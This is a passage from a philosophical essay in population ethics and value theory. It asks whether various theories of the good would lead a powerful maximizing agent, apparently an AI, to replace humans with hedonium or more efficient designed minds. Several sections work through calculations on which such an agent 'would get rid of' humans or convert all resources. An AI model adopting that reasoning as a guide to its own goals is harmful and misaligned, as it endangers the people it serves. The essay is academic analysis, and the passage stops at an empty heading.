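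There is a standard argument against such claims. Imagine a long series of lives that starts with Haydn's and ends with the oyster's, in which each life is only slightly less rich than the one before. Perhaps the second Haydn has a slightly worse ear for harmony. It seems that a longer life could make up for such a small loss. If doubling the length is always enough, and it takes fifty steps to get from Haydn to the oyster, then an oyster life of

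$$77 \times 2^{50} \approx 87 \text{ quadrillion years}$$

is better than Haydn's. To avoid this, Mill would have to say that at some step no extra length could make up for the loss, even though the two lives hardly differ. As Crisp asks, why should a small change make an infinitely large difference in value?

One could answer that extra years add less and less value, so that the value of each kind of life has a limit, slightly lower than the limit for the kind before it. A long enough life of one kind would then be better than any life of the next kind, however long, yet no step would make an infinite difference. The problem with this answer is that it makes the oyster's later years worth less than its early ones, although it enjoys its ten millionth bask in the water as much as its first. Still, it may be better than answering that some step is more important than it looks, perhaps the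 one at which the creature stops understanding anything or loving anyone, because understanding and love can fade gradually too.

Hurka doubts that any good has infinite priority over another. If virtue had infinite priority over pleasure, a virtuous person in constant agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and her life would get worse if she became ecstatically happy but slightly less virtuous.

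Even if Mill is right, it isn't clear that his view helps humans. Crisp observes that a pleasure is higher or lower only in comparison with another. He would choose the taste of a particular cappuccino over any amount of scratching an itch, and reading philosophy over any amount of that cappuccino. There is no obvious reason why the ranking should stop at humans. Some mind's understanding of music might surpass Haydn's in the way that Haydn's surpasses the oyster's. If so, no number of human lives would be worth as much as that mind's life, and the case for replacing us would be stronger than it is under ordinary hedonism. Mill's test would not settle the matter, because it relies on judges who have experienced both kinds of pleasure, and no human has.

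### Super-achievers and super-friends

Shulman and Bostrom argue in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that many goods on the usual lists could reach superhuman levels. Knowledge is one example. Hurka reports that many writers consider knowledge most valuable when it covers a wide range of times and places and explains many other things a person knows, as a physical law explains countless particular events. A mind that could hold all of physics in mind at once, and see how the weather on a distant planet follows from it, would have far more of this good than any physicist. A copy of that mind would have the same knowledge from its first moment, whereas a human child needs about twenty years to learn a small part of what is already known.

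Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could also surpass humans in moral virtue. Such a mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and always want to do what is right, while every human adult has done something wrong.

On one view of virtue, an agent maximizing it might build huge communities of minds that are pleased by one another's good fortune. Hurka describes this view, on which virtue consists of appropriate attitudes to other goods and evils, such as being pleased that someone else is happy. He thinks an instance of virtue is always worth less than its object. Compassion for someone's pain therefore can't be as good as the pain is bad, so the agent has no reason to hurt one person to make another feel sorry for her. However, many minds can be pleased about the same thing. Suppose each such attitude is worth up to half as much as its object, and a thousand minds are pleased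 about a discovery worth 10 to the mind that made it. If the values of their attitudes simply add up, the total could be 5,000.

Friendship seems harder to improve on, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest it might reduce to a few constituents, such as loyalty, an understanding of each other's personality and interests, and a shared past. A designer could combine these more efficiently than human life does, so digital minds might have more and deeper friendships that last much longer. Hurka gives some support to the idea that close relationships are made up of other goods. He thinks love might be so valuable because it involves intense enjoyment, thorough knowledge of another person, shared long-term goals and virtue.

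Shulman and Bostrom take their account of achievement from the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas. On this account, the best achievements are challenging goals reached through a plan that divides into smaller plans, which divide again. For example, a woman who builds a boat and sails it around the world has to learn carpentry and navigation, each of which has its own parts. A digital mind could carry out much more elaborate plans because it would never lose interest or get distracted.

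As with pleasure, the relevant measure is how much of these goods a mind produces *per unit of resources*, and a mind that understands everything might require enormous resources. But humans are unlikely to be the most efficient source of knowledge or achievement. We sleep for about a third of our lives, forget most of what we learn, and die with our projects unfinished. A designer who can avoid even some of this should be able to produce more knowledge and achievement with the same resources.

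The resulting universe would have little in common with hedonium. Its inhabitants might be devoted to their colleagues and work with them for millions of years on problems that no human could understand. Many people who find hedonium horrible might be glad that such a civilization existed. But if an achievement's value depends only on the structure of the plan behind it, even something as silly as spending eons on trillions of nested plans for arranging pebbles could count as valuable. Requiring the goal to be worthwhile would rule this out, but a designer could easily give these minds better goals, and they would still use the matter that humans need.

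### Whether stricter requirements help humans

Perhaps knowledge is good only as part of a whole life. An agent would then have no reason to fill the universe with tiny devices that each know one theorem. This view would also explain why a discovery seems to mean more after years of failure. But a designed mind could fail for years too. It could have a childhood and teachers, change its views about what matters, and look back on its life in old age. Some philosophers think the best life has a variety of goods instead of a great amount of one, and a mind that lived for ten thousand years could achieve that more easily. If human lives have value because they are short, the agent could make its minds mortal.

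Another requirement is that the goods involve a real world shared with others, which the experience machine cannot offer. Weijers has some evidence about which part of this people care about. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), he reports offering 140 American online participants a permanent place on a machine that would simulate their friends and family, and 42% thought it best for themselves to accept. He told another 101 people that their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, so refusing would not keep them together, and 68% thought it best to accept. The philosopher Basil Smith had suggested that people who don't want to leave their current life may be holding on to relationships they value, which isn't a bias. The result fits this suggestion, although Weijers leaves open how much people need the relationships to be real and how much they only want to keep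 experiencing them.

If the experience machine lacks real company, a virtual world with many conscious inhabitants can supply it. They could talk to one another, and nobody would have to hide from them that they run on computers. They could also prove theorems as real as any that humans prove.

Some goods may require the physical world. A simulated mountaineer has not climbed a mountain, even if she knows it is simulated and enjoys herself. An agent that accepted this would have to keep some mountains and give its minds bodies to climb them. This would be much less efficient than simulating everything, so the universe would contain fewer minds and more physical landscape. But the mountaineers need not be human, and the agent could make them stronger and braver than we are.

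Friendship might resist Shulman and Bostrom's method if it is more than the sum of its parts. Suppose a designer creates two minds, makes them loyal to each other, and gives them false memories of a summer together at the seaside. Many people would deny that they are friends. They seem to lack the summer itself, and perhaps having chosen each other. The designer could instead create minds with a talent for friendship, let them meet, and give them as many real summers together as it takes. Friendship may also involve putting a few people ahead of everyone else, in which case nobody can have ten thousand close friends. The designer would then create many small groups of friends rather than one enormous group. None of this bears on whether existing friendships have a value that new ones could not replace.

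Parfit discussed a view in 1984 that seems to offer a more direct objection to filling the universe with hedonium. On this view, pleasure and worthwhile activity are valuable only together. Bare bliss is worthless because there is nothing worthwhile in it to enjoy, and knowledge is worthless to someone who takes no pleasure in it. Hurka finds a similar view in Mill, except that pleasure and activity each have a little value on their own.

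The table compares this composite view with a simple list that adds the two goods. It uses made-up numbers for how much of each good one unit of resources would produce, and represents the composite view by counting only the smaller amount.

| Use of one unit | Pleasure | Worthwhile activity | Sum | Composite view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonium | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Joyless super-achiever | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
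| Super-achiever who loves the work | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Human | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With these numbers, the simple list favours hedonium even though it includes other goods. The composite view ranks humans above both hedonium and the joyless super-achiever, which neither hedonism nor the simple list does. But it ranks the super-achiever who loves the work higher still, and a designer who chooses what a mind does can presumably also choose what it enjoys. Humans would rank highest only if no designed mind could combine pleasure and worthwhile activity as well as we do, and it is hard to see why that should be so, given that many people spend most of the day at work that bores them.

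Crisp raises a problem for this view. If knowledge can make an enjoyable experience better, it is unclear why it should add nothing to one that isn't enjoyable. The mathematician who had a miserable winter would gain nothing from her understanding until she began to enjoy it, and would then gain a great deal. Someone who finds this implausible can also count knowledge as valuable without enjoyment, but then joyless super-achievers become valuable again.

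### Flourishing as a member of a kind

Perfectionists might object that all these comparisons ignore what kind of being is living the life. Hurka notes that philosophers often extend perfectionism from humans to every natural thing. An oak that grows tall and produces acorns does well as an oak, and it would make no sense to pity it for lacking friends.

Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could flourish in this way, since they could exercise their characteristic capacities and get their purpose from their creator's intentions or from the process that shaped them, much as we got ours from evolution. They expect these minds to flourish at least as much as humans and probably somewhat more, but concede that it is less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

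One difficulty is comparing flourishing between kinds of beings. If we measure how fully each being has developed its own nature, a magnificent oak would score higher than most humans. An agent maximizing the total score should then create things whose natures are easy to fulfil. If a creator's intentions can determine a thing's nature, a program made only to count to ten flourishes completely in a fraction of a second. The agent could run an astronomical number of these programs, just as an agent following a desire theory could create minds that want only fourteen stars. If only living things counted, the agent might fill the universe with moss.

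To avoid this, a perfectionist could judge all beings on a single scale, by how much they have developed a capacity that matters wherever it occurs. Aristotle thought rationality was fundamental to humans, while Marx emphasized cooperative, productive work and Nietzsche the will to power. Such a scale can explain why a human life is worth more than an oak's, but for the same reason it puts a mind with far greater capacities above a human. And if the agent maximizes rationality alone, the result may be terrible. Hurka points out that someone who carries out a complicated plan to hurt many people seems to use reason as much as someone who helps them, and that a person in pain can still develop her nature. He concludes that the most plausible perfectionist theories probably must recognize several separate goods. If those goods include pleasure and virtue, the agent would again build virtuous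 super-achievers who enjoy themselves.

Hegel and the British philosopher F. H. Bradley found value in unity among different things. On their view, a whole is better the more its parts differ and the more closely they fit together. Combining two such wholes into a larger one adds value, so an agent might try to join everything within reach into one gigantic mind or civilization. Humans could in principle be some of the parts, but other beings might be just as different from one another and easier to fit together.

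There may also be no scale that applies to all kinds of being. Perhaps there is no answer to whether a flourishing oak has a better life than a flourishing wolf. In that case, perfectionism gives an agent no reason to replace humans with some other kind of being. But it also gives no reason to fill an empty galaxy with humans, and it doesn't imply that a universe without humans would be worse. An agent looking for the best outcome would find several that it could not rank, and the theory would allow it to choose one without us. Someone could add that only the flourishing of existing beings counts, which might well protect humans, but a hedonist could add the same restriction.

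The version most favourable to humans says that *only* the development of human nature has value. Its defenders would have to explain what makes our nature special without appealing to reason or love, since other minds might have more of both. Even if they succeeded, the agent would have reason to raise new humans in ideal conditions on every planet it could make habitable, and to give them resources taken from anyone who was developing less well. The universe would fill with humans, but the new ones could still displace the people alive today.

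## How goods combine and whether value has a ceiling

Pluralists, who think that several things are good in themselves, may object that hedonium lacks balance. A universe full of joyless scholars would have the same fault. To decide how much of each good to produce, an agent needs to know how the goods combine as well as what they are, and adding them up is only one possibility.

### Wholes worth more or less than their parts

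The British philosopher G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Philosophers call such wholes organic unities. In *The Ideal*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore distinguished the value that a thing has "as a whole", which arises solely from the combination of its parts, from the value that it has "on the whole":

$$\text{value on the whole} = \text{value as a whole} + \text{sum of the values of the parts}$$

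His example is vindictive punishment. Suppose that a man's cruelty has a value of −10, and that the pain of his punishment also has a value of −10. If it is fitting for cruel people to suffer, the combination might be worth 12 as a whole, so that the cruelty and the punishment together come to −8 on the whole. That is still bad, but less bad than the cruelty alone. (The numbers are only illustrative, and Moore didn't commit himself to this view of punishment.)

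Moore also thought hedonism absurd. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), he objected that it ranks a world with nothing but pleasure above a world that has slightly less pleasure but also has knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. It is easy to agree with him when the difference in pleasure is slight, but hedonium would contain vastly more pleasure than the alternatives. One can also agree with Moore without believing in organic unities, by adding some value for knowledge and love to the total.

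If there are organic unities, each region that an agent evaluates separately has to be large enough to contain a complete one. The agent would still fill the universe with copies of the best region. It would have to plan everything at once only if the whole universe formed a single unity, and even then there would be a best plan, which might not include humans.

The best whole might have bad parts. Moore used the term "mixed goods" for things that are good on the whole although they contain something evil or ugly. If there are such goods, a perfectly pleasant universe could be worse than one with some hardship in it. Human lives can include that hardship, but an agent could also design minds whose lives include it.

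### Dividing resources between two goods

The idea of an organic unity is too general to tell an agent what to build, so it helps to look at particular rules. Suppose that an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between pleasure and knowledge, and that designed minds can turn one unit into either 8 units of pleasure or 2 units of knowledge. If $x$ units go to pleasure, the universe will contain

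$$P = 8x \quad \text{and} \quad K = 2(100 - x)$$

units of pleasure and knowledge.

The simplest rule is a weighted sum, such as $P + 3K$, on which a unit of knowledge counts three times as much as a unit of pleasure. Each unit of resources then adds 8 if it goes to pleasure and 6 if it goes to knowledge, no matter what the agent does with the other 99. The agent therefore spends everything on pleasure. If knowledge counted five times as much as pleasure, a unit of resources would add 10 as knowledge, and the agent would spend everything on knowledge. A mixture is as good as the alternatives only if the weight is exactly 4, and it is never better. So a pluralist who adds goods up still ends up with just one of them, whichever adds the most value per unit of resources.

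Someone who thinks that pleasure is worthless without knowledge, and knowledge without pleasure, could multiply them:

$$P \times K = 8x \cdot 2(100 - x) = 16x(100 - x)$$

This is greatest when $x = 50$, so half the resources go to each good, even though a unit of pleasure takes only a quarter of the resources that a unit of the other good takes. That difference doesn't affect the division. If a unit of pleasure took a tenth as many resources, the product would be ten times larger for every division, and an even split would still be best. Giving pleasure a larger share requires a different rule, such as $P^3 \times K$, under which pleasure gets 75 units of resources.

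A third possibility is that each good has its own ceiling. Say that the value of each approaches 100 without ever reaching it, and is halfway there at 80 units of the good:

$$\frac{100P}{P + 80} + \frac{100K}{K + 80}$$

The best division now gives 40 units of resources to pleasure and 60 to knowledge, for a value of 80 + 60 = 140. Knowledge gets more because it takes more resources to produce. Pleasure takes so few that 40 units bring it to 80% of its ceiling, after which further resources do more good in knowledge. But this rule doesn't always call for both goods. An agent with only 10 units would put them all into pleasure.

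Both the product and the separate ceilings apply here to the totals for the whole universe, so the same minds need not have both goods. The agent could use half the resources for hedonium and the other half for scholars who never enjoy anything, and still get the highest possible product. A pluralist who finds this absurd can say that the goods must combine within each life, as on the composite view that Parfit discussed. But if the values of the lives then add up, the agent would again design one best life and repeat it.

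### A ceiling on the total

It is hard to believe that the billionth galaxy of happy minds matters as much as the first. This may suggest that value as a whole has a ceiling, rather than each good separately. Suppose that the weighted sum $S = P + 3K$ is only a measure of how much good there is, and that the value of this much good is

$$f(S) = \frac{200S}{S + 200}$$

which approaches 200 as $S$ grows. The table shows four ways of dividing the 100 units under each rule.

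| Units for pleasure / knowledge | Weighted sum | Ceiling on the weighted sum | Product | Separate ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 800 | 160.0 | 0 | 90.9 |
| 50 / 50 | 700 | 155.6 | 40,000 | 138.9 |
| 40 / 60 | 680 | 154.5 | 38,400 | 140.0 |
| 0 / 100 | 600 | 150.0 | 0 | 71.4 |

The ceiling on the weighted sum brings the numbers closer together but doesn't change their order. If $f$ always increases, then $f(S_1)$ is greater than $f(S_2)$ exactly when $S_1$ is greater than $S_2$. An agent that knows what each option will lead to therefore makes the same choice with or without the ceiling, and converts everything into the good that yields the most value per unit of resources. Of the two kinds of ceiling, only ceilings on separate goods change the best mix.

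A ceiling on total value does change how much is at stake. Suppose the agent has 10,000 units of resources, and sparing humans would take up 100 of them. To make the case for sparing them as weak as possible, assume they produce neither pleasure nor knowledge. Without a ceiling, sparing them reduces total value by 1%. With a ceiling, it falls from 199.501 to 199.496, a loss of about 0.0025%. The world without humans still ranks higher, so an agent that always does what is best would get rid of them to gain the extra 0.005.

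A ceiling can change what the agent should do when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose an existing civilization has a weighted sum of 2,000, and converting everything would raise this to 80,000, but with a 10% chance of ending up with nothing, perhaps because the new minds turn out not to feel anything. Without a ceiling, the expected value of conversion is 72,000, far more than 2,000. With the ceiling, it is 179.6, while the existing civilization is worth 181.8, so the agent should leave the civilization alone. Without the risk, conversion would have the higher value even with the ceiling.

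It also matters whether value can reach its ceiling or only approach it. If value reached the ceiling, converting anything more would add nothing, so a world that spares humans could tie for best.

### Fussy and easygoing views

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best one we could feasibly get, and "fussy" if only a narrow range would. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives on Earth or beyond, with little suffering among animals or digital beings. A powerful agent that left us this utopia would give up little of the achievable value if an easygoing view is right, but almost all of it if a fussy view is right.

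They measure value by comparing gambles. The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1, and extinction 0. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. Futures above 0.5 are "mostly great". They define extinction as humans dying out with no morally valuable successor to replace them. If hedonium is valuable, replacing humanity with it wouldn't count as extinction, so this scale gives no special weight to whether humans survive.

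One of their reasons for being fussy is that the value of the future may be a product of several factors. Happy and free clones might lack diversity, and a wide variety of happy engineered drones might lack autonomy. In their simplest model, each of $N$ independent factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the expected product is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^N$$

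With five factors, this is about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034. A single bad factor is enough to ruin the result. For example, the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

The product of five factors is about 0.64 at the 99.99th percentile. A future is mostly great if it reaches half of that, and only about 0.6% do. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest calling a view fussy if fewer than 1% of futures are mostly great under it, so the model narrowly counts as fussy.

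However, the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each factor ranged from 0.5 to 1, because even a serious flaw left half the value intact, the expected product would be about 0.24. If the factors kept their original range but rose and fell together instead of varying independently, it would be 1/6. The model also excludes futures that are worse than nothing. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill set these aside to keep the argument focused, not because they consider them very unlikely.

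The calculation also concerns futures that nobody steers very hard towards the best outcome. Bostrom's AI would aim straight for that outcome and might well achieve it. For such an agent, a narrow target means that a world that would delight humans probably falls far short of the best.

Whether the agent should then build the best world is a separate question. In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) says he is not asking people to maximize the good by any means whatsoever.

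### Views without a ceiling

On what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a linear view, the most value an agent can create is roughly proportional to its resources. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. To come close to the maximum, an agent would have to use nearly all those galaxies in almost exactly the right way, because the best use of resources is probably far better than most others.

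They support this last claim by noting that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases far exceed the rest. They think the same is true of good experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky described the bliss that came with his epilepsy in similar terms. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

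This isn't strong evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that Russell and Dostoevsky were exaggerating, and people's ratings of their memories are of little use for estimating value per unit of resources. But it would be surprising if the best of an astronomical number of possible arrangements were only slightly better than a typical one. Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that being unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail is enough to give one's expectations a fat tail.

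On linear views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This implication is unattractive, which is a good reason to look for a ceiling on value.

### A ceiling on the value of everything

If value has a ceiling, it most naturally applies to the value of the entire universe, including the parts we will never see. Leading cosmological theories imply that the whole universe is vastly larger than the observable part, and it may be infinite. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it very likely that it contains a great many civilizations. Anything that happens in our part would then add only a tiny amount to what already exists, and over such a small range, a smooth curve relating total goods to value is almost straight.

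The formula $f(S)$ above illustrates this. If the universe contains nothing else, increasing $S$ from 0 to 400 adds 133 to the value, and increasing it from 400 to 800 adds 27, a fifth as much. If other civilizations have already produced a sum of one million, the second 400 adds 99.9% as much as the first. The agent's last galaxy is then worth almost as much as its first, so it has no reason to slow down.

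The same reasoning rules out the mixtures in the table. Suppose that distant civilizations have 100,000 units of pleasure and 100,000 units of knowledge, and that each good has a ceiling for the universe as a whole. The agent's 100 units are too few to bring either good noticeably closer to its ceiling, so it should spend them all on pleasure, which takes fewer resources per unit. If those civilizations had more than about twice as much pleasure as knowledge, it should spend everything on knowledge instead. The product rule also tells the agent to spend everything on one good, but the switch to knowledge happens when there is about four times as much pleasure as knowledge. Our part of the universe would then contain only one good, even though the universe as a whole would contain both.

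All this assumes that other civilizations exist, though nobody has observed one, and that they have produced a finite amount of good. If an infinite universe already contains infinitely many happy beings, it may have reached the ceiling long ago, in which case nothing anyone does makes a difference. That would remove both the reason for conversion and the reason to prevent it.

One could put the ceiling on the *difference* that humanity makes, so that the value of our actions doesn't depend on distant aliens. But suppose that other civilizations have created either 0 or 10 units of good, with equal probability. Plan A adds 10 units in either case, so the total is 10 or 20. Plan B adds 21 units if the others created nothing and 1 unit if they created 10, so the total is 21 or 11. Plan B is clearly better, because it offers an even chance of 11 or 21 instead of 10 or 20. Yet if adding $d$ units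 has a value of $d/(d + 10)$, Plan A has an expected value of 0.50 and Plan B only 0.38. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe this sort of problem as a violation of stochastic dominance, and they consider it a serious objection to such views.

### Adding up goods and bads

There is a further choice to make, because a universe can contain bad things as well as good ones. One could subtract the bads from the goods and apply the ceiling to the result, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call joint aggregation. Or one could apply a ceiling to the goods and a floor to the bads before combining them, which they call separate aggregation. Let $g$ and $b$ be the amounts of good and bad, and let $v$ be the bounded function:

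$$\text{joint: } v(g - b) \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } v(g) - v(b)$$

Suppose one world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and a second has 5 units of good and nothing bad. If $v(x) = x/(x + 1)$, joint aggregation gives 0.90 for the first world and 0.83 for the second. Separate aggregation gives 0.41 and 0.83, so it favours the second.

Separate aggregation is extremely strict. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the ceiling on goods and that, by symmetry, one star system's worth of bad things gets halfway to the floor. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a civilization spread across all $10^{22}$ reachable stars would then lose half the achievable value if just one part in $10^{22}$ of it were bad.

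This is worrying for humans. A low ceiling seemed to protect them, because a single happy solar system would be almost as good as a universe full of such systems. But human lives contain grief and illness, and perhaps always will, so on this view a solar system of ordinary humans might spoil the rest. An agent could try to free them from suffering, but replacing them with minds that cannot suffer would be safer.

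Joint aggregation, combined with a low ceiling on the difference humanity can make, gives an easygoing view. Its weakness is that tiny changes can have enormous effects on how good the universe is. Suppose a million galaxies of misery exactly cancel out some larger number of happy galaxies. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would then turn a universe no better than extinction into a mostly great one, which is hard to believe.

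Both methods have trouble with very bad futures. If badness has a floor, then once things are bad enough, making them astronomically worse counts for almost nothing, and an agent might accept that for a little happiness. If badness has no floor but goodness has a ceiling, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. Extinction may then be the safest choice, even if hedonium were impossible and no happier minds would replace humans.

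Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, they admit that their intuitions conflict with this conclusion. They would take a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best possible future and a 90% chance of extinction. They think these intuitions are mistaken, but one could just as well treat them as evidence for a low ceiling, since every alternative has serious problems too. The intuitions might also come from an unwillingness to gamble with everyone's lives, and have little to do with how good the utopia is.

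The framework also assumes that, of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this assumption is very substantial. If there is no fact about whether a human civilization is better than a galaxy of hedonium, neither has a place on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent who chooses the humans can't be losing most of the available value.

In the discussion thread, Moorhouse allows that someone can coherently care mainly about their own part of the universe, as long as nothing morally repugnant happens elsewhere. He adds that people in a future with a hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one could have far more joy and freedom than anyone has today, even though such a future may sound barren.

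### Average welfare in a large universe

Some theories deny that more good lives make the world better, but put no ceiling on value. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that the theory ranks outcomes very differently if there are many beings whom our choices don't affect.

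In one example, 10 billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise their welfare to 2 or create any number of new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarianism always favours helping the existing people, because no number of new people at 1.5 can bring the average up to 2.

Now suppose there is also a background population of $N$ beings with an average welfare of $c$. Adding $n$ people with welfare $w$ changes the average by

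$$\frac{Nc + nw}{N + n} - c = \frac{n(w - c)}{N + n}$$

If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the denominator hardly changes, so the best option is the one with the highest $n(w - c)$. Average utilitarianism then agrees with critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up the amount by which each life exceeds a fixed level $c$. If there are a million billion distant beings with a welfare of 1, creating just over 20 billion new people is better than doubling the welfare of the 10 billion who already exist.

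Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for a wide range of theories. Various egalitarian theories, for instance, come to agree with prioritarianism, which adds up welfare after giving extra weight to those who have less of it. For any two options, the theories agree once the background population is large enough. But the size required depends on the options, so at any particular size the theories may still disagree about some of them.

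For hedonium, the background population would have to be enormous. Tarsney and Thomas argue that, with past animals and other beings included, it is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. But an agent with billions of galaxies could create far more minds than have ever lived on Earth. In that case, the argument depends on their more speculative claim that the background population plausibly outnumbers everyone who could ever live in the part of the universe we can affect.

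If that claim is false, average utilitarianism may give no reason to fill galaxies with happy minds, since enough of them to dominate the average would do nearly as well. The theory would still count against humans, because anyone less happy than the average lowers it, and once there are designed minds in a state of bliss, that would include all of us. If the claim is true, the agent has reason to create as many blissful minds as it can, just as it would if welfare added up.

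### Whether any mixture needs humans

None of these rules depends on who supplies the goods, so the agent will still choose whichever minds supply them most efficiently. If humans got 1 unit of knowledge per unit of resources and designed scholars got 2, replacing the scholars with humans would halve the product.

The economic argument that trade lets people with no special talent make a living assumes that those people will exist anyway. Someone who is worse than her neighbour at everything still has a comparative advantage in something, so both gain if she specializes in it. But the agent can use the energy and matter that would have kept her alive to run another copy of the neighbour.

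Adding more goods to the list doesn't obviously help. The Stanford Encyclopedia reproduces one of the most comprehensive lists proposed, by the philosopher William Frankena, which includes life and consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love, just distribution, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. A suitably designed mind could attain any of these. The encyclopedia notes that Frankena leaves out certain wildernesses and species, which some people consider valuable in themselves. A good of that kind might require humans.

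Moorhouse describes a similar disagreement about the future. Some people think a great future must have recognisably human values, and that a world run by AI successors might be empty of what we care about, however much moral reflection went into it. Others think a great future would have to be radically unlike us. People in the first group could still accept designed minds with human values, so their view doesn't necessarily require humans.

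But suppose there is a third good that only humans can supply, such as the continuation of human history. Its value also has a ceiling of 100, and reaches half of that at 90 units. Each unit of resources spent on humans yields one unit of this good. The best division of the 100 units of resources is then 30 for pleasure, 40 for knowledge and 30 for humans. An agent with fewer than 40 units would spend nothing on humans, because pleasure and knowledge would add more value per unit of resources. But if distant civilizations already have 100,000 units each of pleasure and knowledge, and the ceilings apply to the universe as a whole, human history is the only good in short supply, so the agent should spend all 100 units on humans.

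## Whether variety has value and what it would protect

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, drawing on the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, held that two unlike goods together are better than two like ones, other things being equal. Philosophers call this principle *bonum variationis*, the good of variation. An agent that just adds up the value of separate lives or galaxies ignores this principle, so it has no reason to make them different from one another. If the principle is true, a universe of uniform hedonium lacks something of value, even if bliss is the best thing there is.

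### Two paintings and a piece of music

Chisholm's example involves two beautiful paintings that are exactly alike and a beautiful piece of music. If looking at either painting is worth 10 and listening to the music is worth 9, the sum is 20 for both paintings and 19 for one painting and the music, yet it seems better to have the painting and the music. As long as a painting is worth more than the music, swapping the music for a painting raises the sum, whatever the exact numbers and whatever else is in it.

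One could still add up the values by saying that the music is worth more when there is also a painting. It is just as natural to say that the second painting is worth less because the first exists, and there seems to be no way to decide between these descriptions. Either way, an agent can no longer choose what to put in each region without considering the others.

Lemos (2010), in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value*, argues that the importance of variety is a serious problem for theories that sum value. Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, describes the kind of case that he and Chisholm have in mind. Two lives contain the same number of equally good days. In one, the days are suitably different from one another, while in the other the person does exactly the same thing every day. If the varied life is better, its value can't be the sum of the values of its days.

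Lemos also thinks that plausible views about variety should lead us to give up certain ways of arguing about what is good in itself. If variety matters, we can't find out what a day of skiing is worth by adding one to someone's life and checking how much the life improves, because the improvement depends on how much she has already skied.

Heathwood, citing the philosopher Fred Feldman, notes that variety may be good only because of effects such as preventing boredom, and that this may be enough to explain why the varied life seems better. If so, a mind that never gets bored loses nothing by repetition, and a designer could build all its minds that way.

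To test this reply, imagine a woman who visits the same lake every day and forgets it every night, so that each morning it delights her as if for the first time. Most people probably still wouldn't want her life, so boredom can't be the whole explanation. But she also never learns anything that lasts, finishes a long project or gets to know anyone for more than a day. Someone who counts knowledge, achievement and friendship as goods can think her life is worse for those reasons. In a fair test, her life would contain as much of these goods as a varied one, and it is hard to know what to think about that case.

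Even if variety would make her life better, that alone doesn't count against a universe of identical minds. An agent that cared about variety within lives could design one mind with a highly varied life and copy it across every galaxy. Objecting to that requires thinking that variety *between* lives is good, even though no single mind experiences it. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't argue that it is, but they list neglecting it as a possible moral mistake. If diversity matters, future decision-makers who fill the universe almost entirely with identical lives, each optimized for well-being, could lose nearly all the value.

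Practical reasons for variety between lives don't help much. A farmer who plants only one type of potato may lose the whole crop to a single disease, and a society where everyone thinks alike may miss good ideas. But an agent that has protected its minds against disease and found the best design no longer needs variety for either purpose.

### Boredom as something people value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used boredom to illustrate how much could be lost if a single value were missing. He imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time, which most people would consider a terrible waste.

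In *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that we shouldn't expect every intelligent mind to get bored the way people do. Someone facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds should try several at first, but once she knows which one pays best, she should play only that one. An agent that maximizes something will likewise explore until it knows the best option, and then stop. People, by contrast, get tired of their favourite song even if they are sure they will never find a better one.

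Yudkowsky's case for variety is part of his broader view that what people value is complex and doesn't reduce to happiness or any other single good. Frankena's list of goods in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also includes novelty.

It isn't obvious that an impartial agent should care about novelty just because humans do. Boredom presumably evolved because animals that kept doing the same thing missed opportunities elsewhere, but that doesn't show that variety is worthless, since pleasure has an evolutionary explanation too. A more useful question may be whether people would want to get rid of their boredom. Suppose a pill would make you enjoy one song with undiminished delight for the rest of your life and never want to hear or do anything else. Few people would take it, although they might refuse because of everything else they would miss rather than because of the repetition.

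Novelty may be valuable, but an experience is new only in relation to the mind that has it. A sunset can be new to every mind that sees it, even while a trillion others are watching identical sunsets. An agent could therefore create a trillion copies of one mind and give each the same life full of surprises.

### Whether an exact copy adds anything

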